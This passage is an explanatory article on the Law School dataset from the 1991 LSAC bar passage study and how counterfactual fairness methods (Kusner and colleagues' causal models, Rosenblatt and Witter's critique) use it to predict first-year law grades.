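# The Law School dataset as a causal benchmark in algorithmic fairness research

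## The 1991 law student study and the ideas needed to follow the debate

The Law School dataset contains records on about 21,790 people who began studying law in the United States in autumn 1991. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated predictions treat different groups of people, use it mainly to forecast how well a law school applicant will do in the first year, based on the applicant's admission test score and college grades. The forecast should not depend unfairly on the applicant's race or sex.

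These two aims conflict because Black students in the 1991 class had much lower average test scores than white students, and a formula fitted only for accuracy will carry that difference into its forecasts. Deleting the race column does not fix this, because test scores still contain some information about race. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that the school write down a causal model of how race and sex affect the scores, then use it to remove those effects. They tried the idea on the Law School data, and later papers reused both the data and the task.

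Part of the table's appeal is that it is small, with only five columns that matter. Two of them, race and sex, are protected attributes (traits on which a prediction should not unfairly depend), and the outcome is a number rather than a yes or no. The columns also have a rough time order, since race and sex precede college grades and the admission test, which precede law school grades. A first sketch of what affects what therefore needs little argument, though a more careful one needs a great deal. The table also had no obvious replacement. *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) noted that nobody had by then carried out another nationwide study with comparable individual records.

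In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to June 2021 and found the Law School data in 17 of them. It was the sixth most used dataset. The most used, an extract from US census records, appeared in 118 articles. Researchers still use the Law School data. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) both predict first-year grades from records of the 1991 class.

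### How rumours about the bar examination led to the study

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), a nonprofit body of law schools that runs the admission test, collected the data to study who passed the bar examination, the licensing test for lawyers, rather than for fairness research. According to the Council's report, *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study* (Wightman, 1998), the immediate cause was a rumour that so few candidates of colour passed the examination that potential applicants were wondering whether a legal education was worth the time and money.

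In the historical introduction to Wightman's report, Henry Ramsey, a retired judge and former law school dean, describes how critics of affirmative action used the rumours in the late 1980s. Affirmative action in admissions is the practice of weighing race so as to enrol more minority students. The critics argued that it had failed by its own standards, because most of the students it brought in either dropped out or could not pass the bar. Ramsey cites a 1988 newspaper article that put the first-time pass rate of minority candidates at roughly 30 per cent. Defenders of affirmative action could not refute such figures, because they had no national data either, and most state examining boards and supreme courts would not release results to outsiders.

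The Council's Minority Affairs Committee took up the matter in 1988, and in 1989 the Council's board agreed to fund a national study. Linda Wightman, then the Council's vice president for test development and research, directed it. Data collection ran until 1996 and cost four million dollars, according to *A Forked River Runs Through Law School* (Clydesdale, 2004), a sociologist's reanalysis of the same records.

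The Council invited all 172 accredited law schools on the US mainland, and 163 agreed to take part. About 40,000 students entered law school that autumn. Of these, 29,234 returned a questionnaire at the start of their first year, and 27,478 signed a form allowing their schools and the bar examiners to release their results. By the end of the study, 24,814 of those who consented had graduated, and the Council could match 23,103 of the graduates to a bar result. Clydesdale considers it a strength of the design that grades and bar results came from the institutions rather than from the students.

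The bar results have one known flaw. Fourteen states declined to supply them, so for graduates who took the exam there, the Council relied on law schools and on published lists of people who passed, which omit anyone who failed. It matched 967 graduates through these lists alone. Wightman compared their graduation dates with their pass dates and found that at most 64 could have failed once before the recorded pass, too few to affect the national figures.

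Those figures did not support the rumours. Among the 23,086 examinees whose ethnic group the Council knew, 94.8 per cent eventually passed. The rate was 96.7 per cent for white examinees and 77.6 per cent for Black examinees. At the first attempt, the rates were 88.6 per cent overall, 91.9 per cent for white examinees and 61.4 per cent for Black examinees. The gap was large, but even the first-time rate for Black examinees was about double the rumoured rate. Men and women passed at almost the same rate. Law school grades were the best predictor of the result, followed by admission test scores. College grades added almost nothing to a model that already contained both. Wightman concluded that the eventual pass rates of students of colour justified admission practices based on more than test scores and college grades.

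Clydesdale objected that a pass rate among examinees leaves out everyone who dropped out before the bar examination. Among all students who entered law school, 83% of white students and 57% of Black students graduated and passed the bar, a measure the Council's publications do not give. Including the students who left widens the gap in the same cohort from 19 percentage points to 26. The objection is sound, and it applies to any comparison of groups in these data, because each stage from application to the bar removes a different share of each group.

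Causal fairness researchers mostly predict first-year grades rather than bar passage, though other files called the Law School dataset keep bar passage as the outcome.

### The scores and the differences between groups

The benchmark's main variables are the Law School Admission Test score (LSAT), the undergraduate grade-point average (UGPA) and the first-year average in law school (FYA).

Fairness researchers who predict FYA from LSAT scores are using the test for its original purpose. *A History of the Law School Admission Council and the LSAT* (LaPiana, 2001) describes a meeting in the summer of 1947 at which an admissions director and a professor from Columbia University discussed a new test with the College Entrance Examination Board. They wanted its scores to correlate with first-year grades, which they assumed went with later success in study and practice. They considered using bar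 results instead but rejected them because candidates could sit the bar several times and nearly all eventually passed. Schools also already had first-year grades, so the first checks on the test could be done quickly.

The Columbia admissions director had hoped that LSAT scores would correlate with first-year grades at 0.70 or higher, where 1 would mean that the scores determine the grades exactly and 0 that the two have no linear relationship. In the Council's studies for 1990 to 1992, which Wightman cites, the correlation between LSAT and FYA averaged 0.41, and LSAT and UGPA together reached 0.49. Squaring 0.49 gives 0.24, so on this evidence the two measures account for about a quarter of the variation in first-year grades, and no causal model built on them can recover the rest.

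The LSAT scores in the table run from 10 to 48, the scale used from June 1982 to February 1991, rather than the present 120 to 180 described in LSAC's *LSAT Scoring*. Schlegel, a law professor on LSAC's test committee, explains in *The New LSAT* (1992) that the scale was replaced because it had only 39 possible scores and too many candidates had begun to crowd its upper end. People who reached law school tended to have high scores. The mean among the bar examinees was 36.8, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around a mean) of 5.5, while Schlegel puts the mean for everyone who took the test in the late 1980s only modestly above 30.

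UGPA is the average of a student's college grades before law school, on the usual American four-point scale. FYA is a standardised score rather than the grade the student saw. A score of 0 is average, 1 is one standard deviation above average and −1 is one below. The Council had promised the schools confidentiality and, as Clydesdale reports, released law grades only relative to other participants at the same school, which affects any comparison of students across schools. In the version that *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes, FYA ranges from −3.35 to 3.48.

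Wightman gives means and standard deviations by ethnic group only for bar examinees, so the figures below exclude students who dropped out and graduates who never sat the examination. The law grades in the last column are final three-year averages, standardised within each school, rather than FYA.

| Group | Number with an LSAT score | LSAT, mean (SD) | UGPA, mean (SD) | Final law grades, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
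| White | 18,142 | 37.50 (4.89) | 3.26 (0.40) | 0.15 |
| Asian American | 868 | 36.07 (5.83) | 3.22 (0.42) | −0.42 |
| Other Hispanic | 482 | 33.85 (6.04) | 3.14 (0.42) | −0.46 |
| Mexican American | 381 | 33.05 (5.50) | 3.04 (0.40) | −0.70 |
| American Indian | 100 | 32.97 (5.80) | 2.97 (0.48) | −0.71 |
| Puerto Rican | 107 | 32.49 (6.30) | 3.01 (0.40) | −0.70 |
| Black | 1,268 | 29.39 (5.81) | 2.90 (0.43) | −0.99 |

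The difference between white and Black examinees is 8.11 points on the LSAT, or about 1.5 standard deviations, and 0.36 grade points on UGPA, or about 0.9 standard deviations. A method that removes the effect of race from both scores therefore has more to remove from the LSAT. The two groups' distributions overlap, with 59 per cent of white examinees and 12 per cent of Black examinees scoring at or above the average of the entering class.

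Group differences in law grades also do not closely match the differences in entry scores. Asian American examinees scored within a point and a half of white examinees on the LSAT and had almost the same UGPA, yet their law grades were more than half a standard deviation lower, about the same as those of Hispanic examinees, who had lower LSAT scores. The comparison is less clear because grades were standardised within schools and the groups did not attend the same schools in the same proportions. Still, the pattern makes it hard to assume without argument that race affects law grades only through entry scores.

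Differences by sex are slight. Clydesdale notes that women had somewhat better college grades than men and somewhat lower test scores. Race is harder for most methods to handle, and it is also where the data are most limited. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) describes a file of 21,792 students in which 44 per cent are women and less than 6 per cent, or roughly 1,300 people at most, are Black.

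### Causal graphs, structural models and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Suppose students belong to one of two groups and differ in diligence, which nobody has measured. The graph has arrows from group to LSAT, from diligence to LSAT, and from diligence to FYA. The missing arrows are assumptions too. Because there is no arrow from group to diligence, the two groups are equally diligent. Because there is also no arrow to FYA from either group or LSAT, group membership has no effect on law grades.

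A graph gives the arrows but not their strength. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, together with unobserved background terms that stand for everything the graph leaves out. In the formal version that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the model has a set of background variables, a set of observable variables, and a function that computes each observable variable from its direct causes and its background terms. For the example, write A for the group (0 or 1), U for diligence, measured so that its average is 0, and E for all other influences on first-year grades. With invented numbers, the equations might be:

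LSAT = 38 − 6A + U

FYA = 0.1U + E

According to the first equation, being in group 1 lowers a student's test score by six points. If a student in group 1 scored 34, the model can be used to calculate what that student would have scored in group 0. The calculation takes three steps, known in this literature as abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the background term from what is known. Since 34 = 38 − 6 + U, the student's U is 2.
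2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U as it is.
3. Recompute. The LSAT score becomes 38 + 2 = 40.

The answer, 40, is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened to this person under a condition that did not hold. Changing the group label but keeping the score at 34 would describe a different person, because a student in group 0 with a score of 34 has a U of −4 and is much less diligent. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of university admissions. Imagining an applicant as a member of the other sex may also require changing the entrance examination score, because the applicant might have faced different barriers to reaching it.

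The first step, abduction, is subtraction here because the test equation has one unknown. If several unobserved terms affect a score, the data do not determine U exactly, and abduction gives a range of possible values with a probability for each.

The data cannot confirm the equations. Suppose that diligence, U, is distributed symmetrically around 0, and that it raises the score in group 0 but lowers it in group 1, so that the first equation becomes LSAT = 38 − 6A + U when A is 0 and LSAT = 38 − 6A − U when A is 1. Each group then has the same distribution of LSAT scores as before, but the student who scored 34 now has a U of −2, and the counterfactual score in group 0 is 36 instead of 40. Few people would believe the new equation, but they would reject it because of what they think about diligence and tests, since the scores fit both equations equally well. Kusner and colleagues concede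 that infinitely many sets of structural equations are compatible with the same observations, and that the untestable parts are conjectures.

### Standards of fairness and the measure of error

Counterfactual fairness applies this machinery to a forecast. It requires that a person's forecast be the same, according to a given structural causal model, as it would have been had the person's protected attribute been different. In symbols, write Ŷ(a) for the forecast recomputed with the attribute set to a, and X for the person's other recorded data. The condition is then

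P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible forecast y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The part after the bar is the same on both sides, which is what makes this a comparison of a person with the same person, and not with a member of another group who has similar scores.

The obvious alternative is the unaware predictor, which uses LSAT and UGPA but leaves out race and sex. In the invented example, it uses only the LSAT. If the groups are equal in size and U has a standard deviation of 5, the best straight-line forecast of FYA is about 0.07 × (LSAT − 35). This gives −0.07 for the student who scored 34 and 0.35 for the same student's counterfactual score of 40. The forecast depends on group membership even though the formula leaves it out, and in this model that dependence is unjustified because the group has no effect on law grades.

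Adding the protected attribute to the forecast makes it counterfactually fair. A forecast of 0.1 × (LSAT − 38 + 6A) uses the group to undo the six-point penalty, which leaves 0.1U, or 0.2 for this student in either group. This works only because the graph has no arrow from group to FYA. Suppose that membership of group 1 also lowers first-year grades by 0.3, say because teaching at the school suits one group better. The most accurate forecast from LSAT and group then also subtracts 0.3 for members of group 1, so it changes with the group and is no longer counterfactually fair. Whether using the protected attribute makes this forecast fair or unfair therefore depends on whether that arrow exists, and for real students nobody can tell that from the table of scores.

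Demographic parity does without a causal model. It requires that forecasts have the same distribution in every protected group:

P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1)

The unaware forecast fails this test because it averages 0.21 in group 0 and −0.21 in group 1. The forecast 0.1U passes because diligence has the same distribution in both groups. The two standards agree here, but they can disagree. Suppose a school assigned forecasts by diligence in group 0 and then assigned the same set of forecasts at random in group 1. The distributions would match, but the forecasts would violate counterfactual fairness because those in group 1 would be unrelated to each student's diligence.

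Researchers generally measure the accuracy of FYA predictions with the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values. If a method misses one student's FYA by 0.6 and another's by 0.8, the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.64, their average is 0.5, and the RMSE is about 0.71. A lower RMSE is better, and squaring gives large errors extra weight.

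An RMSE means little without a baseline. When the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, a school that forecasts the average for everybody has an RMSE of exactly 1. A straight-line forecast with the correlation of 0.49 that the Council found for LSAT and UGPA together would lower that to about 0.87, an improvement of about 13 per cent. A fair method that gives up accuracy loses some of that improvement.

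## The case that an explicit causal model makes fair prediction possible

A law school that wants to forecast first-year grades fairly has to interpret the group differences in its records. Kusner and colleagues believe that social bias affects LSAT, UGPA and FYA, so a school cannot make its forecast fair just by choosing among these scores. It needs a causal model that separates the effects of race and sex from the rest of the student's record.

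### Bias in the scores and in the grades

Kusner and colleagues' conference poster gives examples of how bias can enter a school record, citing education research for each. A shortage of minority teachers affects how minority students do, schools may place students of different races in different classes, and teachers may believe that some students have behaviour problems. These examples make it plausible that part of the gap in test scores and grades comes from unequal treatment. They do not show how large that part is, and the Law School data have no columns on teachers or class placement that could be used to estimate it.

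Many standards of fairness compare forecasts with what later happened. Equality of opportunity, for example, requires that among people who later succeed, the same share of each group received a favourable forecast. A school that applies this standard to first-year grades (FYA) treats those grades as an accurate measure of its students. If bias also lowers Black students' law grades, forecasts can meet the standard and still reproduce that bias. Kusner and colleagues therefore distinguish Y, the outcome produced by an unfair world, from Ŷ, the forecast the school acts on. Ŷ should carry as much information about Y as possible without passing on the effects of race and sex.

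Kusner and colleagues use the same distinction to respond to a proof by other researchers. The proof shows that when the outcome is associated with the protected attribute, equality of opportunity generally conflicts with predictive parity, which requires that among people with a favourable forecast, the same share of each group succeeds. Kusner and colleagues reply that in such cases the attribute is probably a cause of the outcome, and that neither standard is then a good guide because both measure forecasts against a biased outcome. This reply assumes that no common cause produces both a person's race and their grades, which they expect to hold for demographic traits.

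The law gives a further reason to think in causal terms. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, point out that a plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment, the legal term for intentional discrimination, has to show a causal connection between the protected trait and the decision, so a correlation between race and rejection is not enough.

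### The definition and the lemma that makes it usable

Counterfactual fairness compares two predictions for the same person, one with the protected attribute A set to its actual value a and one with A set to another value a′. Both predictions use the same evidence, which consists of a and the rest of the person's record, x. The evidence excludes the outcome Y, first-year grades, because applicants don't have them yet. The school must therefore infer an applicant's background variables from the application alone.

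Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker condition that compares only averages. It requires the overall rate of favourable forecasts to be the same whether everyone's race is set to one value or to another. They rejected it because a forecast could meet it while strongly disadvantaging half the population and strongly favouring the other half. Arguing that this would not happen in practice requires a claim about what would have happened to individuals, which is itself a counterfactual claim.

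The definition is hard to check directly because it concerns versions of people whom nobody can observe. Kusner and colleagues' Lemma 1 gives a rule for building forecasts that satisfy it. A forecast is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that do not descend from the protected attribute. A variable descends from race if a chain of arrows leads from race to it.

The proof follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Let W be a variable that does not descend from A.

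1. Abduction uses the same evidence, x and a, on both sides of the definition, so both sides start with the same probabilities for the background terms.
2. Action changes only the equation for A. Neither A nor anything that descends from A appears in the equations that determine W.
3. Prediction therefore gives W the same distribution whether A is set to a or to a′, and any forecast computed from such variables also has the same distribution.

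The background terms normally have no arrows leading into them, so a school may use them freely in a forecast. This makes the method practical, because the school can forecast from an inferred trait even if every score it has on file is biased.

The lemma gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, since a formula can also use race to cancel race's effect on a score, as in the example of diligence. Satisfying the lemma doesn't make a forecast accurate, because even a coin toss satisfies it. For accuracy, the modeller must separately look for the function of the permitted variables that best predicts the real outcome.

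Kusner and colleagues combine these ideas in an algorithm they call FairLearning. For each student in the training data, the algorithm draws many possible values of the background terms, according to their probability under the causal model given that student's record. It replaces the student's row with one row for each draw and fits an ordinary predictor to the enlarged table. To make a prediction for a new applicant, it draws background values in the same way and averages the resulting predictions.

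If a parent's race affects an applicant's race, a prediction that used the parent's race would satisfy the lemma, because the parent's race is not a descendant of the applicant's. Kusner and colleagues answer that anyone who protects race should also protect its causes in the graph.

The other refinement is for cases where part of an attribute's effect seems acceptable. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they tended to apply to more competitive courses. Someone who thinks applicants chose their courses freely may want to keep the effect of sex through course choice and remove only direct discrimination. A path-dependent version of the definition allows this if the modeller specifies which causal paths are unfair. Kusner and colleagues did not use this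 version on the law school data, where they treated every effect of race and sex as unfair.

### Three levels of assumption

How much a school can extract from its records depends on how much it is prepared to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the modeller assumes | What the forecast may use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which observed variables descend from the protected attribute | Only the observed variables that do not |
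| 2 | Unobserved traits that influence the observed variables with some randomness | The probable values of those traits |
| 3 | An exact equation for each variable, with an error term | The error terms, calculated from the record |

Level 1 is the safest, since it needs no equations or hidden variables, but it rules out every variable in this dataset. Apart from race and sex, the record contains only LSAT and UGPA, and Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect both. The best Level 1 forecast therefore gives every applicant the same predicted grade. Kusner and colleagues expect the same difficulty in many other problems, because race and sex come before almost everything else that an institution records about a person.

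At Levels 2 and 3, biased scores can be used as evidence about something unbiased, but this requires stronger assumptions. Makhlouf and colleagues explain that when a counterfactual question cannot be answered from the data and the graph, the analyst needs a complete model that specifies the unobserved terms and their distributions.

### Level 2: unobserved knowledge

At Level 2, Kusner and colleagues suppose that each student has an amount of knowledge, K, which nobody has measured. Write R and S for race and sex, with a separate weight for each category. The model is

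K ~ Normal(0, 1)

UGPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from the distribution". Knowledge follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. College grades and first-year grades follow bell curves whose centres depend on knowledge, race and sex. The LSAT score is a whole number, and the model draws it from a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts. Because of the exponential, race multiplies the expected LSAT score by a factor instead of adding points to it.

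The graph has nine arrows. Three run from knowledge to UGPA, LSAT and FYA, three run from race to the same scores, and three run from sex. The absent arrows matter at least as much:

- No arrow runs from race or sex to knowledge. The model therefore assumes that all groups are equally knowledgeable on average, and it attributes every difference in their average scores to the effects of race and sex on the scores.
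- No arrow runs from LSAT or UGPA to FYA. The scores are symptoms of knowledge and do not themselves influence law school grades. Raising an applicant's LSAT score without changing what the applicant knows would leave the first-year grade where it was.
- No arrow joins UGPA and LSAT, so once knowledge, race and sex are fixed, college grades reveal nothing more about the test score.

Other researchers have drawn different graphs for the same columns, some with arrows from the entry scores to FYA.

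Kusner and colleagues used Stan, a programming language for statistical models, to estimate a range of plausible values of K for each student. A student whose scores are high for their race and sex probably has a high K, but the estimate is uncertain because the scores contain noise. Their predictor, which they named Fair K, forecasts FYA from K alone.

### Level 3: what race and sex leave unexplained

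At Level 3 the knowledge variable disappears, and each score becomes the sum of a part due to race and sex and a part specific to the student:

UGPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁

LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + e₂

FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + e₃

The graph has arrows from race and sex to each of the three scores, and each score also has an arrow from its own error term, e₁, e₂ or e₃. As at Level 2, no arrow runs from LSAT or UGPA to FYA. The error terms must be independent of race and sex, but they may be correlated with one another. Students who do better on the LSAT than the model predicts also tend to do better in law school than it predicts. The method depends on this correlation, because without it e₁ and e₂ would carry no information about FYA.

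The modeller first predicts UGPA and LSAT from race and sex alone, then subtracts the predictions from the actual scores. The differences, called residuals, are the estimates of e₁ and e₂. The modeller then fits a second model that predicts FYA from the residuals. Kusner and colleagues named this predictor Fair Add.

A simplified example with race alone shows what the subtraction does. It compares a Black student with an LSAT score of 35 and a white student with a score of 40, both with a UGPA of 3.20. The averages come from Wightman's table of bar examinees, so they would differ slightly in the file that Kusner and colleagues used.

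| | Black student | White student |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT score | 35 | 40 |
| Average LSAT in own group | 29.39 | 37.50 |
| LSAT residual | +5.61 | +2.50 |
| UGPA | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Average UGPA in own group | 2.90 | 3.26 |
| UGPA residual | +0.30 | −0.06 |
| LSAT score had the student been of the other race | 43.11 | 31.89 |

An unaware predictor ranks the white student higher because the two students have equal college grades and the white student scored five points higher on the test. The Level 3 predictor ranks the Black student higher on both measures. The Black student's counterfactual score is 43.11, which is the white average of 37.50 plus the student's residual of 5.61. The forecast for this imagined white student is computed by subtracting 37.50 again, which leaves 5.61. The forecast is therefore the same in both cases, as the definition requires.

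To calculate the residual, the school has to enter the applicant's race in the formula, so a forecast that is fair in this sense is not race-blind. Kusner and colleagues justify this by saying that the formula uses race only to recover a quantity that race did not affect. That justification depends on how good the model is. The model treats the whole 8.11-point gap between the group averages as an effect of race that the school ought to remove. It does not account for how admissions offices chose the students in the data, and it assumes that changing a person's race is a meaningful operation, which some philosophers and statisticians deny.

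### How well the equations fit

Some features of these models are open to checking, and the published figures are enough for a rough check.

The Level 2 model uses a Poisson distribution for LSAT scores, so their variance equals their mean for students with the same knowledge, race and sex. If white students average 37.5, the model implies that their scores have a standard deviation of at least √37.5, or about 6.1, before differences in knowledge add to the spread. The standard deviation among white examinees in Wightman's table is 4.89, so the model implies more randomness in the test than the scores contain.

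The equation for FYA has a similar fault. It fixes the random part of first-year grades at a standard deviation of 1, which implies that no forecast from the entry scores, race and sex can have a typical error much below 1. But Kusner and colleagues' best predictor has an error of 0.873.

The Level 3 model requires the LSAT residuals to have the same distribution in every group. Among the examinees, their standard deviation is 5.81 for Black students and 4.89 for white students. With groups of 1,268 and about 18,000, that difference is too large to be due to chance. The additive equation can also produce impossible scores. A Black student who scored 40 has a residual of 10.61 and a counterfactual score of 48.11, but the highest possible score was 48.

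These faults don't refute the general method, because a modeller could replace the Poisson distribution, estimate the spread of FYA instead of fixing it, and let the residuals vary more in one group than in another. But they matter to anyone who treats the two published models as descriptions of American law students. They may also have made Fair K less accurate, since a model that overstates the noise in the LSAT gives the score too little weight when estimating a student's knowledge.

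The choice of equation also changes the counterfactuals, even though the multiplicative and additive models fit the same two averages. At Level 2, being white instead of Black multiplies the expected LSAT score by 37.50/29.39, or about 1.28. A Black student whose knowledge implies an expected score of 35 would therefore have an expected score of about 44.7 as a white student, about 1.5 points more than the 43.1 that the additive model gives for the student in the table.

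### What the experiment found

Kusner and colleagues used 80 per cent of the 21,790 students for training and 20 per cent, or about 4,360, for testing. They compared the two fair predictors with the unaware predictor and a full predictor, which also used race and sex. The errors on the test set were as follows.

| Predictor | Information used to forecast FYA | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, UGPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
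| Unaware | LSAT and UGPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of LSAT and UGPA | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The four predictors rank in accuracy as the theory predicts. The full predictor is the most accurate because race and sex help to predict real grades, including any part of those grades that bias produced. Fair Add does better than Fair K, which fits the idea that stronger assumptions let a predictor extract more from the same data. Fair Add's error is about 3 per cent higher than the unaware predictor's, and Fair K's is about 4 per cent higher. Kusner and colleagues call this a small sacrifice of accuracy. Whether it is small depends on how much any of the four improves on predicting the average grade for everyone, which they do not report.

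*Fair Machine Learning Using Causal Inference*, a replication published with its code, found the same ranking of the four predictors, with errors of 0.873, 0.896, 0.918 and 0.936 in the order of the table. The error for Fair K differs most from the original, by 0.007, and that predictor also took more than 45 hours of computer sampling. The replication confirms the arithmetic but does not test the causal assumptions.

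Kusner and colleagues almost certainly fitted ordinary linear regressions for all four predictors, although they write that they used logistic regression. Logistic regression is normally used for yes-or-no outcomes and produces a probability between 0 and 1, whereas FYA is a continuous score that is negative for about half of all students. The paper's plots of predicted FYA extend well below zero, which a logistic regression could not produce.

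A reviewer of Kusner and colleagues' paper for the 2017 conference asked whether the Level 2 approach was necessary. One could instead subtract the effects of race and sex from each score and use the main common factor in what remained as a measure of knowledge, without heavy computation. The results give some support to this doubt, since Fair Add, which uses a similar subtraction, was more accurate than Fair K. On these data, the causal model mostly contributes a justification for subtracting and the claim that the remainder belongs to the student and not to the group. Some critics conclude that the method amounts to equalising predictions across groups.

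### The audit of the two ordinary predictors

Kusner and colleagues also wanted to know how unfair the full and unaware predictors were. Real data cannot show this directly, since each student appears with only one race and one sex. They therefore assumed the Level 2 model was true, fitted its weights to the data and used it to generate artificial students.

The procedure used the model to generate two versions of the data, one with each student's recorded race and sex and the other with race or sex changed and knowledge held fixed. The full and unaware predictors were fitted to both versions, and the distributions of predicted FYA were overlaid for changes between Black and white, Asian and white, Mexican and white, and female and male. If a predictor is fair, the two distributions should coincide.

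For all three changes of race, the full predictor's curves diverged. The unaware predictor's curves also diverged, but by less. This is consistent with the model, in which race affects the unaware predictions only through the entry scores, while the full predictor also picks up the direct effect of race on first-year grades. Leaving out race therefore reduced the unfairness in this test but did not remove it.

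The curves for men and women nearly coincided. Kusner and colleagues traced this to the fitted weights for sex, which were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women in the equation for college grades and 1.1 for both in the equation for the LSAT. They concluded that sex has only a very weak causal link to the entry scores. That is accurate for the LSAT, but the weights for college grades differ by 0.13. If the equation applies to UGPA as recorded, this difference is in grade points and is roughly a third of the gap between Black and white examinees. The ordinary predictors look fair to women and men partly because the LSAT, where the weights are equal, contributes more to the forecast than college grades do.

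The audit is weaker evidence than the table of errors because its finding about race follows largely from the assumed Level 2 graph, which has an arrow from race to LSAT. If the weight on that arrow is not zero, a prediction that relies on the LSAT without correcting for race will generally change when race does. The data are needed only to estimate the size of the change.

The plots also compare whole distributions, while the definition concerns individuals. The plots can therefore reveal unfairness, but matching curves do not prove that a predictor is fair to each person.

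### The limits that the authors accept

Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable could not in general confirm the structural equations, because experiments show how groups respond, not what the same person would have done under both conditions. They regard any such model as provisional, to be changed if someone later measures a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, and the measurements contradict the model.

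Kusner and colleagues also state that the experiment assumes a ground truth compatible with a synthetic model. They wanted to see how the algorithm behaves with a limited number of students when the causal assumptions are correct. In the supplement, they anticipate the objection that their method was bound to perform well under a model that satisfies its assumptions. They reply that researchers usually assess causal inference methods on simulated data that satisfy the methods' assumptions, and that checking whether a particular model matches the real world is a separate task with its own literature.

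The reply is reasonable for a paper that introduces a definition, but it does not help a law school that wants to know whether these forecasts would be fair to its applicants, because the separate task is the main one for that school. Another reviewer of Kusner and colleagues' paper had raised this point and asked for experiments in which the assumptions fail, for example because scores contain measurement error or race affects some students more than others. The reviewer found the definition the most convincing contribution, followed by the algorithm and then the experiments.

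*When Worlds Collide*, a 2017 companion paper by the same four researchers, addresses part of the problem by proposing a search for a forecast that is approximately fair under several competing models at once. A school whose staff disagree about the effect of race on first-year grades could write down each view as a model and look for a forecast that is close to fair under all of them.

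## The case that the causal model adds little to equalising predictions across groups

The Level 3 method subtracts group averages from each student's scores, which leaves Black and white students with the same average forecast. A school could do that without a causal graph. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that every counterfactually fair forecast has the same distribution in each group, which is all that demographic parity requires. They also argue that any forecast that meets demographic parity needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. If they are right, a law school can skip the causal model and equalise its forecasts directly. Their running example is the law school task, with Kusner and colleagues' causal graph.

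### The two theorems

The argument starts from a condition on latent variables, the unobserved traits (such as knowledge in the Level 2 model) used to compute a fair prediction. Rosenblatt and Witter require these traits to be independent of race and sex, because otherwise a person's supposed merit would depend on a protected attribute. The Level 2 and Level 3 models both assume this independence.

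Theorem 5 states that, under this condition, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The proof moves from individuals to groups by averaging.

1. Take the students in group a who share a record x. Counterfactual fairness gives their forecasts the same distribution under their own label, a, as under the other label, a′.
2. Average over all the records in group a, weighting each by how common it is there. The equality survives the averaging, so P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a).
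3. The forecast on the right depends only on the label a′ and the latent trait. The trait has the same distribution in both groups, so members of group a who were relabelled a′ would receive the same range of forecasts as the real members of group a′. In symbols, P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a′).

Together, the two equations imply demographic parity. The theorem also provides an easy check on a supposedly fair method. If its forecasts have different distributions in different groups, then either the method is not counterfactually fair or its latent variables are not independent of the protected attribute.

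Theorem 4 goes in the opposite direction, showing that any forecast that satisfies demographic parity can be redefined as a counterfactually fair one that gives every student the same number. The proof treats the original forecast as the latent variable, u, and defines a new forecast that returns u whatever the student's group. Demographic parity makes u independent of the group, and changing the group label doesn't change the new forecast because its formula ignores the label, so the new forecast is counterfactually fair.

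This construction applies even to the earlier example of a school that matches two groups' forecasts by assigning them at random in one group. Those forecasts satisfy demographic parity, so Theorem 4 applies. The construction then treats the random number a student drew as that student's latent trait, even though the number did not affect the student's LSAT score or grades.

### Rescaling without a causal graph

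If the theorems are correct, a simple rule should do the work of a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter propose two. The simpler one starts from an ordinary forecast, ȳ, and rescales it to a common mean and spread:

ŷ = μ + σ(ȳ − μₐ)/σₐ

Here μₐ and σₐ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecasts in the student's own group, and μ and σ are those for all students. In an invented example, forecasts for Black students average −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and forecasts for all students average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A Black student with a forecast of −0.5 is one standard deviation above the group's average, so the new forecast is one standard deviation above the overall average, or 0.4.

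This rule equalises the whole distribution only if the forecasts follow a bell curve in every group. The other rule uses percentiles, so it does not need this assumption. A student at the 80th percentile of forecasts for Black students receives the forecast at the 80th percentile among all students.

Neither rule changes anyone's rank within a group. Rosenblatt and Witter make this a separate goal, called preserving group ordering. If one Black woman has a higher forecast than another before the correction, she should still have a higher one after it. They argue that unexplained changes of order can hide technical faults and make a supposedly fair system harder to trust. The goal has some practical appeal, since an admissions officer could explain the correction to an applicant in one sentence.

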